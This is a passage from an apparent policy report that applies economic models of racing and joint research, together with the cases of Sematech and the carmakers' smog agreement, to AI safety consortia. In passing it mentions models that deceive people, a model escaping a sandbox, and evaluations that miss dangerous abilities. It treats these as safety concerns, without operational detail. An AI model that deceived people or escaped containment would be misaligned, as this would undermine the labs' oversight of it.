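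Between the cutoffs, firms can be stuck in a race that both would prefer to avoid. In one example, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that will race regardless. The leader would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it paced until the rival caught up, compared with 0.3448 if it raced at once. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither has a reason to expect restraint from the other. An agreement might supply one, and the threat of returning to a race could enforce the agreement. Pacing also has to begin before capabilities are far ahead of safety, because beyond that point the leader prefers to keep racing.

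This threat works only if a firm notices when its rival speeds up. Labs often use a new model internally before they release it, which Fudenberg and Koh represent as a lag *L* between building a model and revealing it. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the speed of safety as a fraction of top speed. If the lag is six months and *g* is one half, the racing firm is three months of full-speed work ahead by the time its rival can react. For an intermediate range of dangers, firms pace themselves only if the lag is short enough. If the danger is low, no lag is short enough, and if it is very high, firms pace themselves at any lag.

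Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for example by letting evaluators from an organisation such as METR work inside them. For two labs in the intermediate range, a consortium that only exchanged reliable information about unreleased models might therefore achieve much of what a merger would. In the *Strategic Preemption* model, however, verification slows the race during development but destabilises the final stage, when one firm may break away from the others.

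The safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model advances at the same rate however much the firms spend. Their results are about delay and do not show whether firms that hold back would also put more money or staff into safety.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms launch too late, at least from their own point of view. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each have a new AI technology and do not know whether it is safe. A firm can launch immediately or spend the first period on internal tests, which may miss a fault. A launch shows for certain whether the firm's own technology is safe. It also gives the rival some evidence about its own technology, because the two are similar.

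Suppose internal tests are perfect. Each technology has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, a safe one earns a profit of 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs its owner 4.5 in liability. Launching untested has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so two firms acting together would wait and test. Now suppose the risks are perfectly correlated, both periods count equally, and a firm that launches first keeps 75 percent of the market when its rival follows. Going first then brings an expected gain of 0.2, which outweighs the loss of 0.1. Both firms launch immediately, and each earns 0.35 instead of the 0.40 it would have earned had both waited.

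If the first firm keeps only 60 percent of the market, the gain falls to 0.08 and there are two stable outcomes. Either both firms wait, or both launch because each expects the other to. Choi and his co-authors call the second outcome a race to the bottom driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out.

When tests are poor and the technologies are very similar, competition can instead delay launches. The best way to find out whether a technology is safe may be to watch a rival launch a similar one, so each firm hopes the other will take the risk. Because of this free-riding on information, one or both firms wait even though joint profits would be highest if both launched. Firms that merged would launch sooner.

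That result depends on the assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe technology after one period and prevent any further harm. A lab that lost control of an AI system might be unable to do this, which makes the result more convincing for faults that a lab can correct after release, such as bad medical advice. In the model, each firm also keeps its test results private, but a consortium whose members pooled theirs might learn enough to make a trial on the public less attractive.

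Higher joint profits are not always better for the public either. Choi and his co-authors show that even a monopolist launches at the right time only if its liability equals the total harm divided by one plus the ratio of consumer benefit to the firm's profit. If the harm would be 10 and consumers gain as much as the firm does, the liability has to be 5. If the liability is lower, a merged lab would be willing to launch when the risk is too high.

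### From one decision-maker to several owners

The merged lab in these models has one owner, or several who want the same thing. Members of a real consortium would disagree, if only about how dangerous AI is. In Gan's model, a member who thinks full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe wants to spend 0.06 percent of computing power on capability research, while one who puts the chance at 25 percent wants to spend 0.72 percent. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, development would take 69 months at the first member's preferred spending and about 48 months at the second's. Both want to go much more slowly than racing labs, but their preferred timelines differ by about 21 months. The models don't include bargaining or vetoes, so they cannot predict which member would prevail or how long the two would take to agree.

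Members would also be tempted to cheat if they kept their own research projects. At the common rule's pace, a lab that secretly gained a month would add about 0.08 percent to the hazard, but the earlier income and better odds of winning the prize would be worth 2.75 percent to it. The temptation is greatest when all the other members follow the rule. Closing members' separate projects would remove it. A consortium that only asked members to slow down would need a way to check that they had.

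Free-riding on safety spending is harder to assess because none of these models has a common safety budget that several members contribute to and hope to benefit from. Gan fixes each lab's safety share, and Fudenberg and Koh let safety improve at no cost, so labs in these two models can't leave the spending to others. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms choose how much to spend, but each spends on its own AGI. The models give a reason to expect more delay from a complete merger, but much less reason to expect a larger safety budget, because owners who are no longer racing may also see less need to pay for safety quickly.

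Merging only some of the labs still leaves a race. If three labs became two, Gan's figures suggest a development period of 27.7 months and a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. That is better than the 18 months and 75 percent with three labs, but much worse than the result of a common rule. Even these figures may be too favourable, because Gan's two labs each have the same computing power as each of the original three, whereas a merged lab would have twice as much as its remaining rival. The model also leaves out foreign labs.

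## Research joint ventures: what pooling does to research spending

The race models leave out budgets that several firms pay into. Economists have studied such budgets since the 1980s, when governments began encouraging competitors to do research jointly. Their work concerns ordinary industrial research, but it explains when firms that pool research spend more on it and when they spend less.

### Two firms, with one budget or two

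Much of this work builds on *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988). In the model, two firms make the same product. Each first chooses how much research to do, *x*, to lower its production costs. Then they compete by choosing how much to sell. The spillover, *β*, is the share of a firm's research that also benefits its rival. If *β* is 0.2 and a firm does 10 units of research, its rival gets the benefit of 2 units.

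The product's price is *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the two firms' total output. Each firm's cost of making one unit is *A* minus its own research and minus *β* times its rival's research. A firm spends *γx*²/2 to do *x* units of research, so each further unit costs more than the last.

The firms look ahead to the competition for sales before they set their research. Given the research that both have done, firm 1 will sell

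*q*₁ = [(*a* − *A*) + (2 − *β*)*x*₁ + (2*β* − 1)*x*₂] / 3*b*

and its profit before research costs will be *b* times the square of that amount. The term in *x*₂ decides what pooling does. Firm 2's research lowers firm 1's costs a little, through the spillover, but it also makes firm 2 a stronger competitor. When *β* is below one half, the term is negative and firm 1 loses from its rival's research. When *β* is above one half, firm 1 gains.

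If each firm sets its own budget to maximise its own profit, each does this much research:

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − *β*) / [4.5*bγ* − (2 − *β*)(1 + *β*)]

If they set a joint budget to maximise their combined profit, while still competing for sales, each does

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(1 + *β*) / [4.5*bγ* − (1 + *β*)²]

A firm that sets its own research budget gives its research a weight of 2 − *β*. A joint budget also counts the effect on the rival, 2*β* − 1, which brings the weight to 1 + *β*. A joint budget therefore raises research only when *β* is above one half. Below one half, some of each firm's research is profitable only because it takes sales from the other firm, and a joint budget cuts that research.

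Let *a* be 20, *A* 10, *b* 1 and *γ* 2, so that *x* units of research cost *x*². When *β* is 0.2, each firm does 2.63 units of research with its own budget and 1.59 with a joint budget. When *β* is 0.5, it does 2.22 units either way. When *β* is 1, meaning everything is shared, it does 1.43 units with its own budget and 4 with a joint one.

Neither arrangement necessarily gives the public enough research. At *β* = 0.2, firms and customers together would do best with 4.69 units per firm, well above the level under either arrangement.

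### Sharing results without sharing the budget

In these examples the spillover is the same whether or not the firms cooperate, but real firms can decide to share more. In 1992 Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang distinguished between coordinating research spending and sharing results. As Hinloopen (1998) explains in *Strategic R&D Cooperatives*, firms can set their research budgets jointly and keep their results to themselves, share all their results while each decides alone what to spend, or do both. Kamien and his co-authors call doing both an "RJV cartel", although its members still compete for customers.

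The table applies d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's formulas to each case, assuming that a fifth of the research leaks out when firms do not share it. "Research used" is a firm's own research plus what it gets from the other firm.

| Arrangement | Research per firm | Spending per firm | Research used per firm | Product price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 2.63 | 6.93 | 3.16 | 11.23 | 12.3 |
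| Joint budget only | 1.59 | 2.52 | 1.90 | 12.06 | 13.2 |
| Shared results only | 1.43 | 2.04 | 2.86 | 11.43 | 16.3 |
| Joint budget and shared results | 4.00 | 16.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 20.0 |

Firms that agree only to share results cut their research spending by 71 percent. Each knows that its discoveries will help its rival just as much as itself, and that it will get the rival's discoveries without paying for them. But the research each firm can use falls by only about a tenth, because it now gets all of its rival's work. By the measures used for safety investment, total spending falls sharply while results per unit spent rise steeply.

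The ordering in the table agrees with a more general result. *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) reports earlier work showing that prices are lowest and profits highest when all the firms in an industry both share results fully and coordinate their spending.

Firms can also correct the incentive without giving a central body control of their budgets. *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development* (Katz, 1986) models firms that agree in advance how to divide costs and results, and then each decide how much research to do. Katz finds that the research each firm can use may fall when firms share more knowledge but no costs, and may rise when they share costs but no extra knowledge. In the example with full sharing, if each firm had to pay half of both firms' research bills, each would choose 4 units on its own, the same as under a joint budget. For AI labs, a contract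 to split the cost of safety work might therefore do as much as a common safety budget, if the labs could agree on which costs count and check each other's bills.

### More research, or cheaper research?

The rise to 4 units depends on how the model adds up research. *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers* (2000) questions whether d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's version is valid when spillovers are large, because two firms researching together then get increasing returns. In the last row of the table, the firms spend 32 between them and each uses 8 units of research, while a firm doing 8 units alone would spend 64. Two laboratories could halve the spending in this way only if they never repeated each other's work.

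In Kamien, Muller and Zang's model, spending spills over instead of results, so a firm's cost reduction depends on its own spending plus a fraction of its rival's, with diminishing returns to the total. With the other numbers unchanged, a firm that does not cooperate spends 5.21 and lowers its unit cost by 2.50. If the firms only share results, each spends 0.78 and lowers its unit cost by 1.25. If they also share a budget, each spends 4.08 and lowers its unit cost by 2.86. For any given spillover, a joint budget still raises spending only when *β* exceeds one half.

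A full pool thus more than doubles spending in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's version and cuts it by about a fifth in Kamien, Muller and Zang's. Both versions predict more useful research from a full pool than from no cooperation, but the cost reduction grows by about 150 percent in the first and only 14 percent in the second. Sharing results alone shrinks the cost reduction by a tenth in the first version and by half in the second.

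Hinloopen also points out that cooperating firms can spend less without learning less, because they stop duplicating work. So a fall in members' research spending, like the one Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated for Sematech, is weak evidence by itself that a consortium did harm.

Some ventures would reduce useful research as well. When competition for customers is fierce, firms pass most of their cost savings on in lower prices, so members have little to gain from finding savings together. Members may also agree to do less research if new products would only replace the ones they already sell, or if only the first inventor would profit and the rest would be driven out. Supporters of a joint AI project want members to stop racing to be first in capability research. They would not want less safety research, but a body that sets both budgets could cut both.

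Kamien and Zang also find that several competing ventures, each with a joint budget and shared results, can lead to lower prices than a single venture for the whole industry. In those cases, two ventures are best. This argument applies poorly to frontier AI because, in the race models, two projects would still race.

### What happened in Japan

Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, used company data to study government-sponsored consortia. Firms that took part often spent more on research and got more out of it. Part of the effect came from knowledge passing between members. However, the government usually paid part of the cost, so the extra spending may be weak evidence about consortia that firms fund alone.

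Their later study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), covers about 145 consortia that began between 1980 and 1992. Branstetter and Sakakibara counted each member's patents in the technologies its consortium worked on, before, during and after the project. They compared these counts with those of similar firms that had not joined, adjusting for research spending and earlier patents.

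In the year a consortium started, members already applied for about 60 percent more patents than the comparison firms. The joint research could hardly have produced that gap so soon. Firms that were already strong in a field probably joined more often, which would make consortia look more effective than they were. In the strictest comparison, which controls for lasting differences between firms, taking part in a consortium raised patenting by about 5 percent.

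The gains also came late. Members' advantage over outsiders shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when about half of the consortia ended, and then grew again. Many consortia owned any patent that came directly out of their joint research, so a member that made a useful discovery had reason to wait until the project ended before patenting it. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that members did this, although firms may also have needed those years to build on what they had learned. Interviews also showed that members often ran a parallel programme of their own when a technology looked profitable. AI labs could do the same with a safety method that also made their models more useful.

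Consortia did better when their members worked on similar technologies. Branstetter and Sakakibara measured this similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing members' patents. Consortia whose members were one standard deviation (0.21) more similar produced about 22 percent more patents. Basic research also went better than applied research. Consortia whose members sold competing products seemed to do worse, but that result weakened in the stricter tests.

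Branstetter and Sakakibara found that the size of a consortium's budget made little difference, and they conclude that its design matters more. They warn that their spending data were rough. For instance, they had to assume that members shared each budget equally.

Leading AI labs use similar methods, which on this evidence favours a joint venture. They are also much closer rivals than most of the Japanese firms were. In the average consortium, a member competed with each of the others in only about 17 percent of its product markets, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell much the same services to the same kinds of customer. The finding on basic research suggests that the labs would gain more from joint research on why models deceive people than from joint work on chatbot filters.

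### Do joint ventures help firms collude?

Firms that meet to discuss research can also discuss prices. Goeree and Helland, in *Do research joint ventures serve a collusive function?*, looked for signs of this in the United States. In 1993 the Department of Justice made its leniency programme much more generous, so that the first member of a cartel to confess automatically escaped criminal charges if no investigation was under way. Collusion became riskier, because any partner might confess first, but joint research remained as useful. If firms joined ventures only for the research, the change should not have affected how many joined.

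Goeree published the final version in 2022 under the name Michelle Sovinsky. It covers ventures formed between 1986 and 2001 and finds that the change reduced the probability of a firm joining one by 41 percent on average among computer and semiconductor makers, 34 percent among telecommunications firms and 33 percent among oil refiners. The estimates vary widely within each industry, from 21 to 90 percent for computer and semiconductor makers.

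The study has no direct evidence of price fixing. Fines rose sharply in the same years, so even firms that were not colluding might have avoided meetings with their rivals. Still, the fall is what one would expect if some firms had joined partly to collude.

Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, used a different test on 785 American ventures registered between 1985 and 1999. If a venture makes its members more efficient, they should sell more and gain market share. If the members collude by selling less, outsiders should take some of their customers. Over three years, joining a venture had no clear effect on market share on average, but firms in ventures without any direct competitor gained 3.4 percentage points.

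Ventures between competitors had almost no effect on average, but the number of rivals mattered. Duso and his co-authors counted the competitors each firm met across all its ventures. Firms in the top quarter by this count lost 2.8 percentage points of market share. The number of partners alone does not seem to explain the loss, since firms with many partners who were not competitors gained share. They estimate that collusion becomes a concern when a firm's ventures connect it to 18 percent or more of its direct competitors. A consortium of the leading AI labs would be far above that. If it included every lab, the market-share test would not work, because no outsiders would be left to gain customers.

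If the two firms in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model share all their research results and also set their sales jointly, each does 5 units of research instead of 4, because it keeps more of the returns. Together they sell 10 units of the product instead of 12, so customers pay more. Colluding on sales as well makes the firms do more research than they would separately only if they share more than about 41 percent of it. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected their original ranking on this point in the erratum to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*.

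### Applying the model to safety research

The erratum also discusses what makes *β* high or low. General research usually spreads more easily than the development of a particular product, and results are easier to copy into standardised products than into specialised ones. Members of a venture learn more from each other than outsiders learn from them, especially if the members work in the same laboratory.

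Some safety knowledge fits the high-spillover case. One lab's tests for dangerous abilities can probably be adapted to another lab's models, and anyone who uses a similar sandbox can learn from a report of how a model escaped. Labs already publish part of this work, so *β* may be high even without a consortium. Joint funding would then be more valuable than a further agreement to share. In the example with *β* at 1, separate budgets pay for little more than a third of the research that a joint budget would.

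Other safety work does little for other labs. Checking a model before release protects that model's users, and guarding its weights protects those weights. The computing power that OpenAI uses to monitor its own models is of no direct use to Anthropic. When one lab delays a release for safety, another lab has to delay its own release to get the same benefit.

When spillovers are low, a joint budget may reduce spending on safety research that also wins customers. Suppose a lab pays for research that makes its model more reliable, and companies switch to it from a competitor. Part of the lab's gain is the competitor's loss. Labs setting a joint budget would count that loss and might fund less of the research, even though customers would have liked more.

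In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, research only lowers production costs, so a rival's research can help a firm only by spilling over. With catastrophic risk, a rival's safeguard can help a lab that learns nothing from it, by preventing a disaster that would have hurt both.

Suppose we add to the model that each unit of a firm's research also gives both firms some protection, worth *h* to each. A firm setting its own budget considers only its own benefit, while firms setting a joint budget consider the benefit to both. The joint budget then raises research whenever *h* is more than (1 − 2*β*)/(2 − *β*) times what the unit adds to the profit, before research costs, of the firm that does it. That fraction is one third when *β* is 0.2 and one half when nothing spills over. For safety work that brings no commercial advantage, a joint budget raises spending however small *h* is.

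A consortium would get this benefit only if its members agreed on roughly how large *h* is and someone had the authority to set the budget to match. A lab that thinks catastrophe unlikely would put *h* near zero and see most joint safety spending as a waste. Even members who agreed on *h* would count only the protection they receive themselves. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm do not own an AI company, and neither consortia nor single labs would budget for those people's losses unless the law made the labs pay for them.

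## Sematech: fourteen chipmakers share a laboratory

American chipmakers began pooling research money in 1987, after losing much of their market to Japan. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalls in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that Japanese plants with the same equipment produced two to three times as many wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, in the same time. Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM, AT&T and Texas Instruments, formed Sematech (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology") to catch up. The members together paid about $100 million a year, and the Defense Department, which worried about relying on foreign chips for weapons, paid about the same.

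Clark McFadden, who introduced Moore's panel, doubted that Sematech would have formed without the government. Federal participation made most of the companies feel they could not risk being left out.

### Dues, staff and a way out

The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989) that each company promised to pay its full share for the first four years and had to give two years' notice before leaving. Dues were 1 percent of a member's chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow, *High-tech R&D subsidies*, 1996). A company with chip sales of $3 billion would therefore have paid 0.5 percent, and one with sales of $50 million would have paid 2 percent.

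Every member had a seat on the board, and so did an association of equipment and materials suppliers. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which oversaw the federal money, had a seat but no vote. Before signing an agreement with Sematech, DARPA used its position as a funder to obtain a promise of clearer milestones and a commitment to spend a fifth of the budget on outside projects. Congress had also created an advisory council to review Sematech's plans. Almost two years later, Sematech was still operating without the council, which had never met because the Secretary of Defense had not sent the President the names of its seven industry members.

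About 220 of Sematech's 400 technical staff were employees of member companies, on loan to its laboratory in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months. They did much of the research and took what they learned back to their companies. Sematech promised not to hire any of them permanently without their employer's consent, which made it safer for companies to send good people.

Sematech's members shared work on chip manufacturing but kept their chip designs to themselves. Sematech did not design or sell chips, and it did not limit members' independent research.

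### What the members would not show each other

Even manufacturing was hard to share. Sematech planned to run complete production lines using members' technology, and IBM and AT&T each supplied the process for a type of memory chip. But AT&T considered its process proprietary, so Sematech could not pass the step-by-step data on to the other members. Sematech's chief operating officer told GAO that the other members would therefore gain nothing if the laboratory raised the line's yield, the percentage of chips that work.

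The members also disagreed about what the laboratory was for. Moore told the National Research Council that some expected it to give them the next generation of technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. He added that Sematech had no full-time leader at first and made little progress despite heavy spending on the production lines.

In 1989 Sematech scaled back the lines and postponed two of its technical targets, one by a year and the other by about six months. It also began putting much more of its money into companies that make chipmaking equipment. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) says the main reason was that members did not want to reveal manufacturing processes that gave them an edge over each other. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) points instead to an internal study, which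 found that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced plants from American suppliers. That threatened the suppliers' survival. The two explanations are compatible, because every member wanted better equipment and could get it without giving up secrets.

Sematech raised its spending on projects with equipment makers from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, out of a budget of $233 million. It had reorganised itself in May 1989, more than two and a half years after the industry set up a task force to plan it. A safety consortium that took as long to find a programme its members could accept would miss several generations of AI models.

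Under the new programme, about 80 percent of Sematech's research money went to projects meant to produce something usable within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. In 1992 DARPA proposed moving federal money to individual projects that it would choose. Sematech officials objected that this would shift the work towards technologies ten years away. Members of an AI consortium might similarly prefer to fund tests of the models they are about to release over research on dangers that only later models will pose.

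### Leaving, and benefiting from outside

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving Sematech, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that it had given up developing advanced manufacturing processes in favour of cash grants to equipment companies. They had been unable to keep the old programme, but could stop funding its replacement by giving two years' notice.

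Helping suppliers also made free-riding easier, because a supplier wants to sell its improved machine to everyone. At first, Sematech barred suppliers from selling equipment developed with its help to non-members for one year. It dropped this rule in 1991 because American suppliers needed to compete worldwide. Members kept only the right to order and receive new equipment first. The head of VLSI Research, a firm that studied the industry, warned GAO that non-members might get much the same benefits as dues-paying members.

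For safety research, giving members a year of exclusive access to results would do more harm than free-riding. If a consortium kept a good test for dangerous abilities from nonmembers, those labs would release models without it, and members would be exposed to any catastrophe that followed. A safety consortium therefore needs to give labs another reason to pay.

Sematech also had trouble attracting smaller companies, and hardly any new American companies ever joined. GAO interviewed executives at ten chipmakers outside it, and most said their companies had not joined because they were too small to afford the minimum dues.

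The federal government planned to fund Sematech for five years but did so for nine. By the time the funding ended in 1996, the government had contributed about $850 million and the members together had contributed about the same. Figures from Ham and colleagues imply that private contributions rose from about $90 million a year in 1995 and 1996 to about $160 million a year in 1997 and 1998, although foreign companies that had joined some projects paid part of this. In 1999 Sematech became International Sematech. Companies that keep paying for research without a subsidy presumably find it useful, but their payments cannot show whether the public also gained.

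### Commitment or sharing?

Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations of what Sematech did for its members. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, Sematech made members pay for research that mostly benefits other firms, so their total research spending would rise. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members had been repeating each other's work, and doing it once in a shared laboratory would let each learn as much as before while spending less.

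Free-riding is a risk under both hypotheses. Under the commitment hypothesis, companies need a reason to join, such as a subsidy or early access to equipment. Under the sharing hypothesis, the consortium needs minimum dues, or each company would pay nothing. Irwin and Klenow argue that only the commitment hypothesis justifies public money, since companies that save money by sharing already have a reason to share.

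The hypotheses predict different changes in spending. Suppose 14 equal members each pay 1 percent of sales in dues and the government doubles the total. The joint budget then equals 28 percent of one member's sales. If a dollar of joint research replaces *θ* dollars of a member's own research, the member can cut its own research by 28*θ* percent of sales. After paying its dues, it spends less overall by

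28*θ* − 1 percent of sales

Under the commitment hypothesis, a member pays dues on top of what it already spends, so its total spending could rise by as much as 1 percent of sales.

Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 American companies classified as chipmakers, covering 1970 to 1993. Only six of Sematech's 14 members were in the data, though these included Intel and Texas Instruments. Their average research spending rose from 10.5 percent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 percent afterwards. The average for non-members rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. Some of that rise could have come from research-heavy companies entering the industry, so Irwin and Klenow adjusted for each company's age, usual level of research and previous year's spending, and for industry-wide changes.

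After these adjustments, membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. Taking 1.4 percent as a typical figure, they calculated that members would have spent about 12 percent of sales on research in 1991 without Sematech, instead of 10.6 percent. The difference is about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's research spending. In the simplified case of 14 equal members, a fall of 1.4 percent of sales implies a *θ* of about 0.086. Each dollar in Sematech's budget would then have replaced almost nine cents of research at each member, or $1.20 in all.

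Irwin and Klenow favour the sharing hypothesis because spending fell. Their spending figure includes the members' dues but not the federal contribution of about $100 million. With that included, total spending would have fallen by closer to $200 million. They also asked all 14 companies whether Sematech had changed their research budgets. Only five replied, of which three said it had made no difference and two said it had let them spend less.

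The evidence from profits is harder to interpret. Under the sharing hypothesis, a member's profit should rise by exactly as much as its research spending falls. Members' profits as a share of sales rose by 5 to 7 percentage points compared with those of other firms, several times the estimated saving, so something besides cheaper research must have helped them. Irwin and Klenow caution against crediting Sematech with the industry's recovery, which coincided with a weaker dollar and a trade agreement that limited foreign competition. Their results for productivity varied too much to be informative.

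### How well the estimate holds up

*SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003), a chapter in a National Academies volume, describes the effect on research spending as small and only marginally statistically significant. "Small" is debatable, since a fall of 1.4 percent of sales is more than a tenth of what members would otherwise have spent on research. Flamm and Wang's doubts about whether the fall happened are more serious.

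Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. They found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped the labels on two sets of figures, research as a share of assets and research as a share of sales. With every company counted equally, the estimated fall in research spending over the full period was 0.01 percent of sales, not the published 1.04 percent. With larger companies given more weight, it remained 1.53 percent. If Sematech reduced research, it seems to have done so mainly at its largest members.

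The comparison group had problems too. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making chips, and another 11 made only simple components such as single transistors. Flamm and Wang limited the sample to makers of integrated circuits and again gave larger companies more weight. They then estimated that membership reduced research spending by about 1.5 percent of sales at first and 2.3 percent in the long run. But a method that corrects a known bias in this kind of estimate put the effect close to zero, with great uncertainty. Adding 46 companies and five more years of data made the results less precise. They conclude that Sematech probably reduced members' research spending somewhat, if such estimates can be believed.

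They also argue that a fall in research spending would not prove the sharing hypothesis, because commitment can lower spending too, as it does in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model when spillovers are low. Sharing can also raise spending. Suppose two companies each need $60 million of preliminary research before they can start a $50 million project of their own that would earn $100 million. Alone, each would lose $10 million, so neither would begin. If they split the preliminary research, each spends $80 million in all and makes a profit of $20 million, and their combined research spending rises from zero to $160 million.

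Safety research could work the same way. A lab might find it too expensive to develop tests for deception and then investigate every suspicious result in its own models. If a consortium supplied the tests, the lab might start paying for the investigations.

GAO was more favourable, concluding in 1992 that Sematech had shown that such a consortium can help improve an industry's technological position while managing public money properly. Sematech was on schedule to demonstrate by the end of the year that companies could make advanced chips using only American equipment, though American chipmakers would still have higher costs than their Japanese competitors, whose yields were better. GAO also thought that Sematech had promised too much at the start and should have noticed the suppliers' decline sooner. Its review relied heavily on progress reports and interviews, including with suppliers and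 people formerly on loan to Sematech, so it could establish that people in the industry found Sematech useful, but not how the industry would have done without it. GAO was uncertain whether a consortium elsewhere would succeed.

### Duplication as waste and as a check

If Sematech did reduce research spending, the reduction was probably harmless, because unknowingly repeating a competitor's failed experiment is mostly a waste of money. Members discovered they had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems. By talking to each other, they learned which solutions had already failed, and Moore says their own research then reached fewer dead ends.

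Relying on a shared method was also less risky for chipmakers because they could quickly detect a bad one. At the end of production, a machine tests every chip on the wafer, and a faulty process produces too many rejects. Safety researchers often have no such test. If an evaluation misses a model's dangerous ability, the result looks the same as it would for a harmless model. The mistake may stay hidden until someone uses the ability or another team, working separately, finds it.

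Suppose three labs have models with the same dangerous ability, and each lab's own tests have a 20 percent chance of missing it. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all three labs miss it is 0.8 percent. The labs then replace their tests with one better set that they share, which has a 10 percent chance of missing it. Each lab now has better tests and pays less for them, but the chance that nobody finds the danger has risen from 0.8 to 10 percent.

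The separate tests protect everyone only if the lab that finds a danger warns the others. The tests also have to differ enough that they don't all miss the same problem. A consortium could therefore do more good by sharing test results than by merging the teams that run the tests.

A consortium could also pay for some repetition on purpose. In the earlier example of three labs that each spent $60 million on much the same tests, it could hire two teams to build the tests separately for $120 million and still save $60 million. But any member trying to cut its dues sees the second team as waste, especially if the two teams usually agree.

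A common plan carries a similar risk. In the mid-1990s, an international offshoot of Sematech and a Japanese consortium prepared the industry for larger wafers, 300 millimetres across. In November 1997, chipmakers still expected the first high-volume plants in 2000. Then the market slumped, and improvements to the existing wafers made the larger ones less urgent, so by 1998 the expected date had slipped to 2002. Equipment makers that had kept to the original timetable, spending $25 million or more on each tool, were worse off than those that had ignored it. Ham and colleagues warn that planning across an industry can concentrate its bets and expose every firm to the same surprise. AI labs that all adopted one method of controlling their models would take the same kind of risk, with much more at stake if the method failed.

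Sematech's experience applies best to safety tools that labs can use without revealing how they build their models. For example, a consortium could pay outside firms to develop software for containing AI agents, much as Sematech paid equipment makers. The experience applies less well to finding out why a model deceives people, because that may require a lab to show its competitors how it trained the model, and AT&T would not reveal even how it made a memory chip.

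## Carmakers' agreements on pollution controls

American carmakers agreed in the 1950s to share what they learned about cutting car pollution, and in 1969 the Justice Department sued them over the agreement. In 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined German carmakers over talks about diesel exhaust. In both cases the authorities accused competing carmakers of cooperating to hold back technology that protects the public.

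### The smog agreement of 1955

Once it became clear in the early 1950s that cars were a source of smog, the large American carmakers began joint research through the Automobile Manufacturers Association. On 1 July 1955 they signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each use the others' patents on pollution controls. According to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 1973), they also promised to exchange all their technical data on these devices. No company could publish its development data, or announce or offer a finished device, unless all the others agreed.

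An appendix to the *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) of the US District Court for the Central District of California lists well over a hundred reports that the companies exchanged, mostly between 1967 and 1969. Many were about measurement, such as how to detect nitric oxide in exhaust or how to make different laboratories' readings agree. But on 17 December 1968, American Motors, Chrysler, Ford and General Motors each presented the pollution controls they planned for their 1970 models. A carmaker that knows its rivals' plans can do only as much as it needs to keep up with them.

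### Removing the reward for being first

Suppose a pollution control costs $30 million to develop, and the first carmaker to fit it earns an extra $20 million a year until its rivals catch up. If they take two years, the carmaker earns an extra $40 million, for a net gain of $10 million. If it has to license the device to them without royalties and hand over its technical data, they may take only six months. It then earns an extra $10 million, for a net loss of $20 million. If all the companies have agreed to install the device on the same date, the developer has no lead and loses the full $30 million.

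Sharing the development cost, as in the economic models of joint research, could restore the companies' incentive to develop the device. They would still have little incentive to install it soon, because it adds to the cost of every car without attracting customers.

Freely sharing a pollution-control device that already exists helps, because every carmaker can fit it at once and sharing can't discourage an invention that has already been made. The harm comes from promising to share future inventions, or from agreeing when to use them.

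When a carmaker announces a working pollution control, it shows regulators that they could require it on every car, so its rivals have a reason to want the announcement delayed. Companies outside the agreement have no such reason. According to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, the Justice Department alleged that the carmakers finally installed certain controls only because outside companies had developed similar ones. W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry were two of the outside companies that developed exhaust controls, but the carmakers rejected their systems and adopted two of their own.

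### What nobody proved

The government sued the four carmakers and their association. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the US District Court for the Central District of California describes the charge as a conspiracy to eliminate competition in researching, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them from others. The carmakers replied that they had done joint research to speed up progress, according to The Pop History Dig, a history website. Chrysler warned that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution.

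A grand jury had already investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone. In October 1969, after eight months of negotiation, the two sides settled through a consent decree, an agreement that a court approves and enforces. The companies ended their cooperation but refused any settlement that required them to admit liability. There was no trial, so no court decided whether they had agreed to delay anything.

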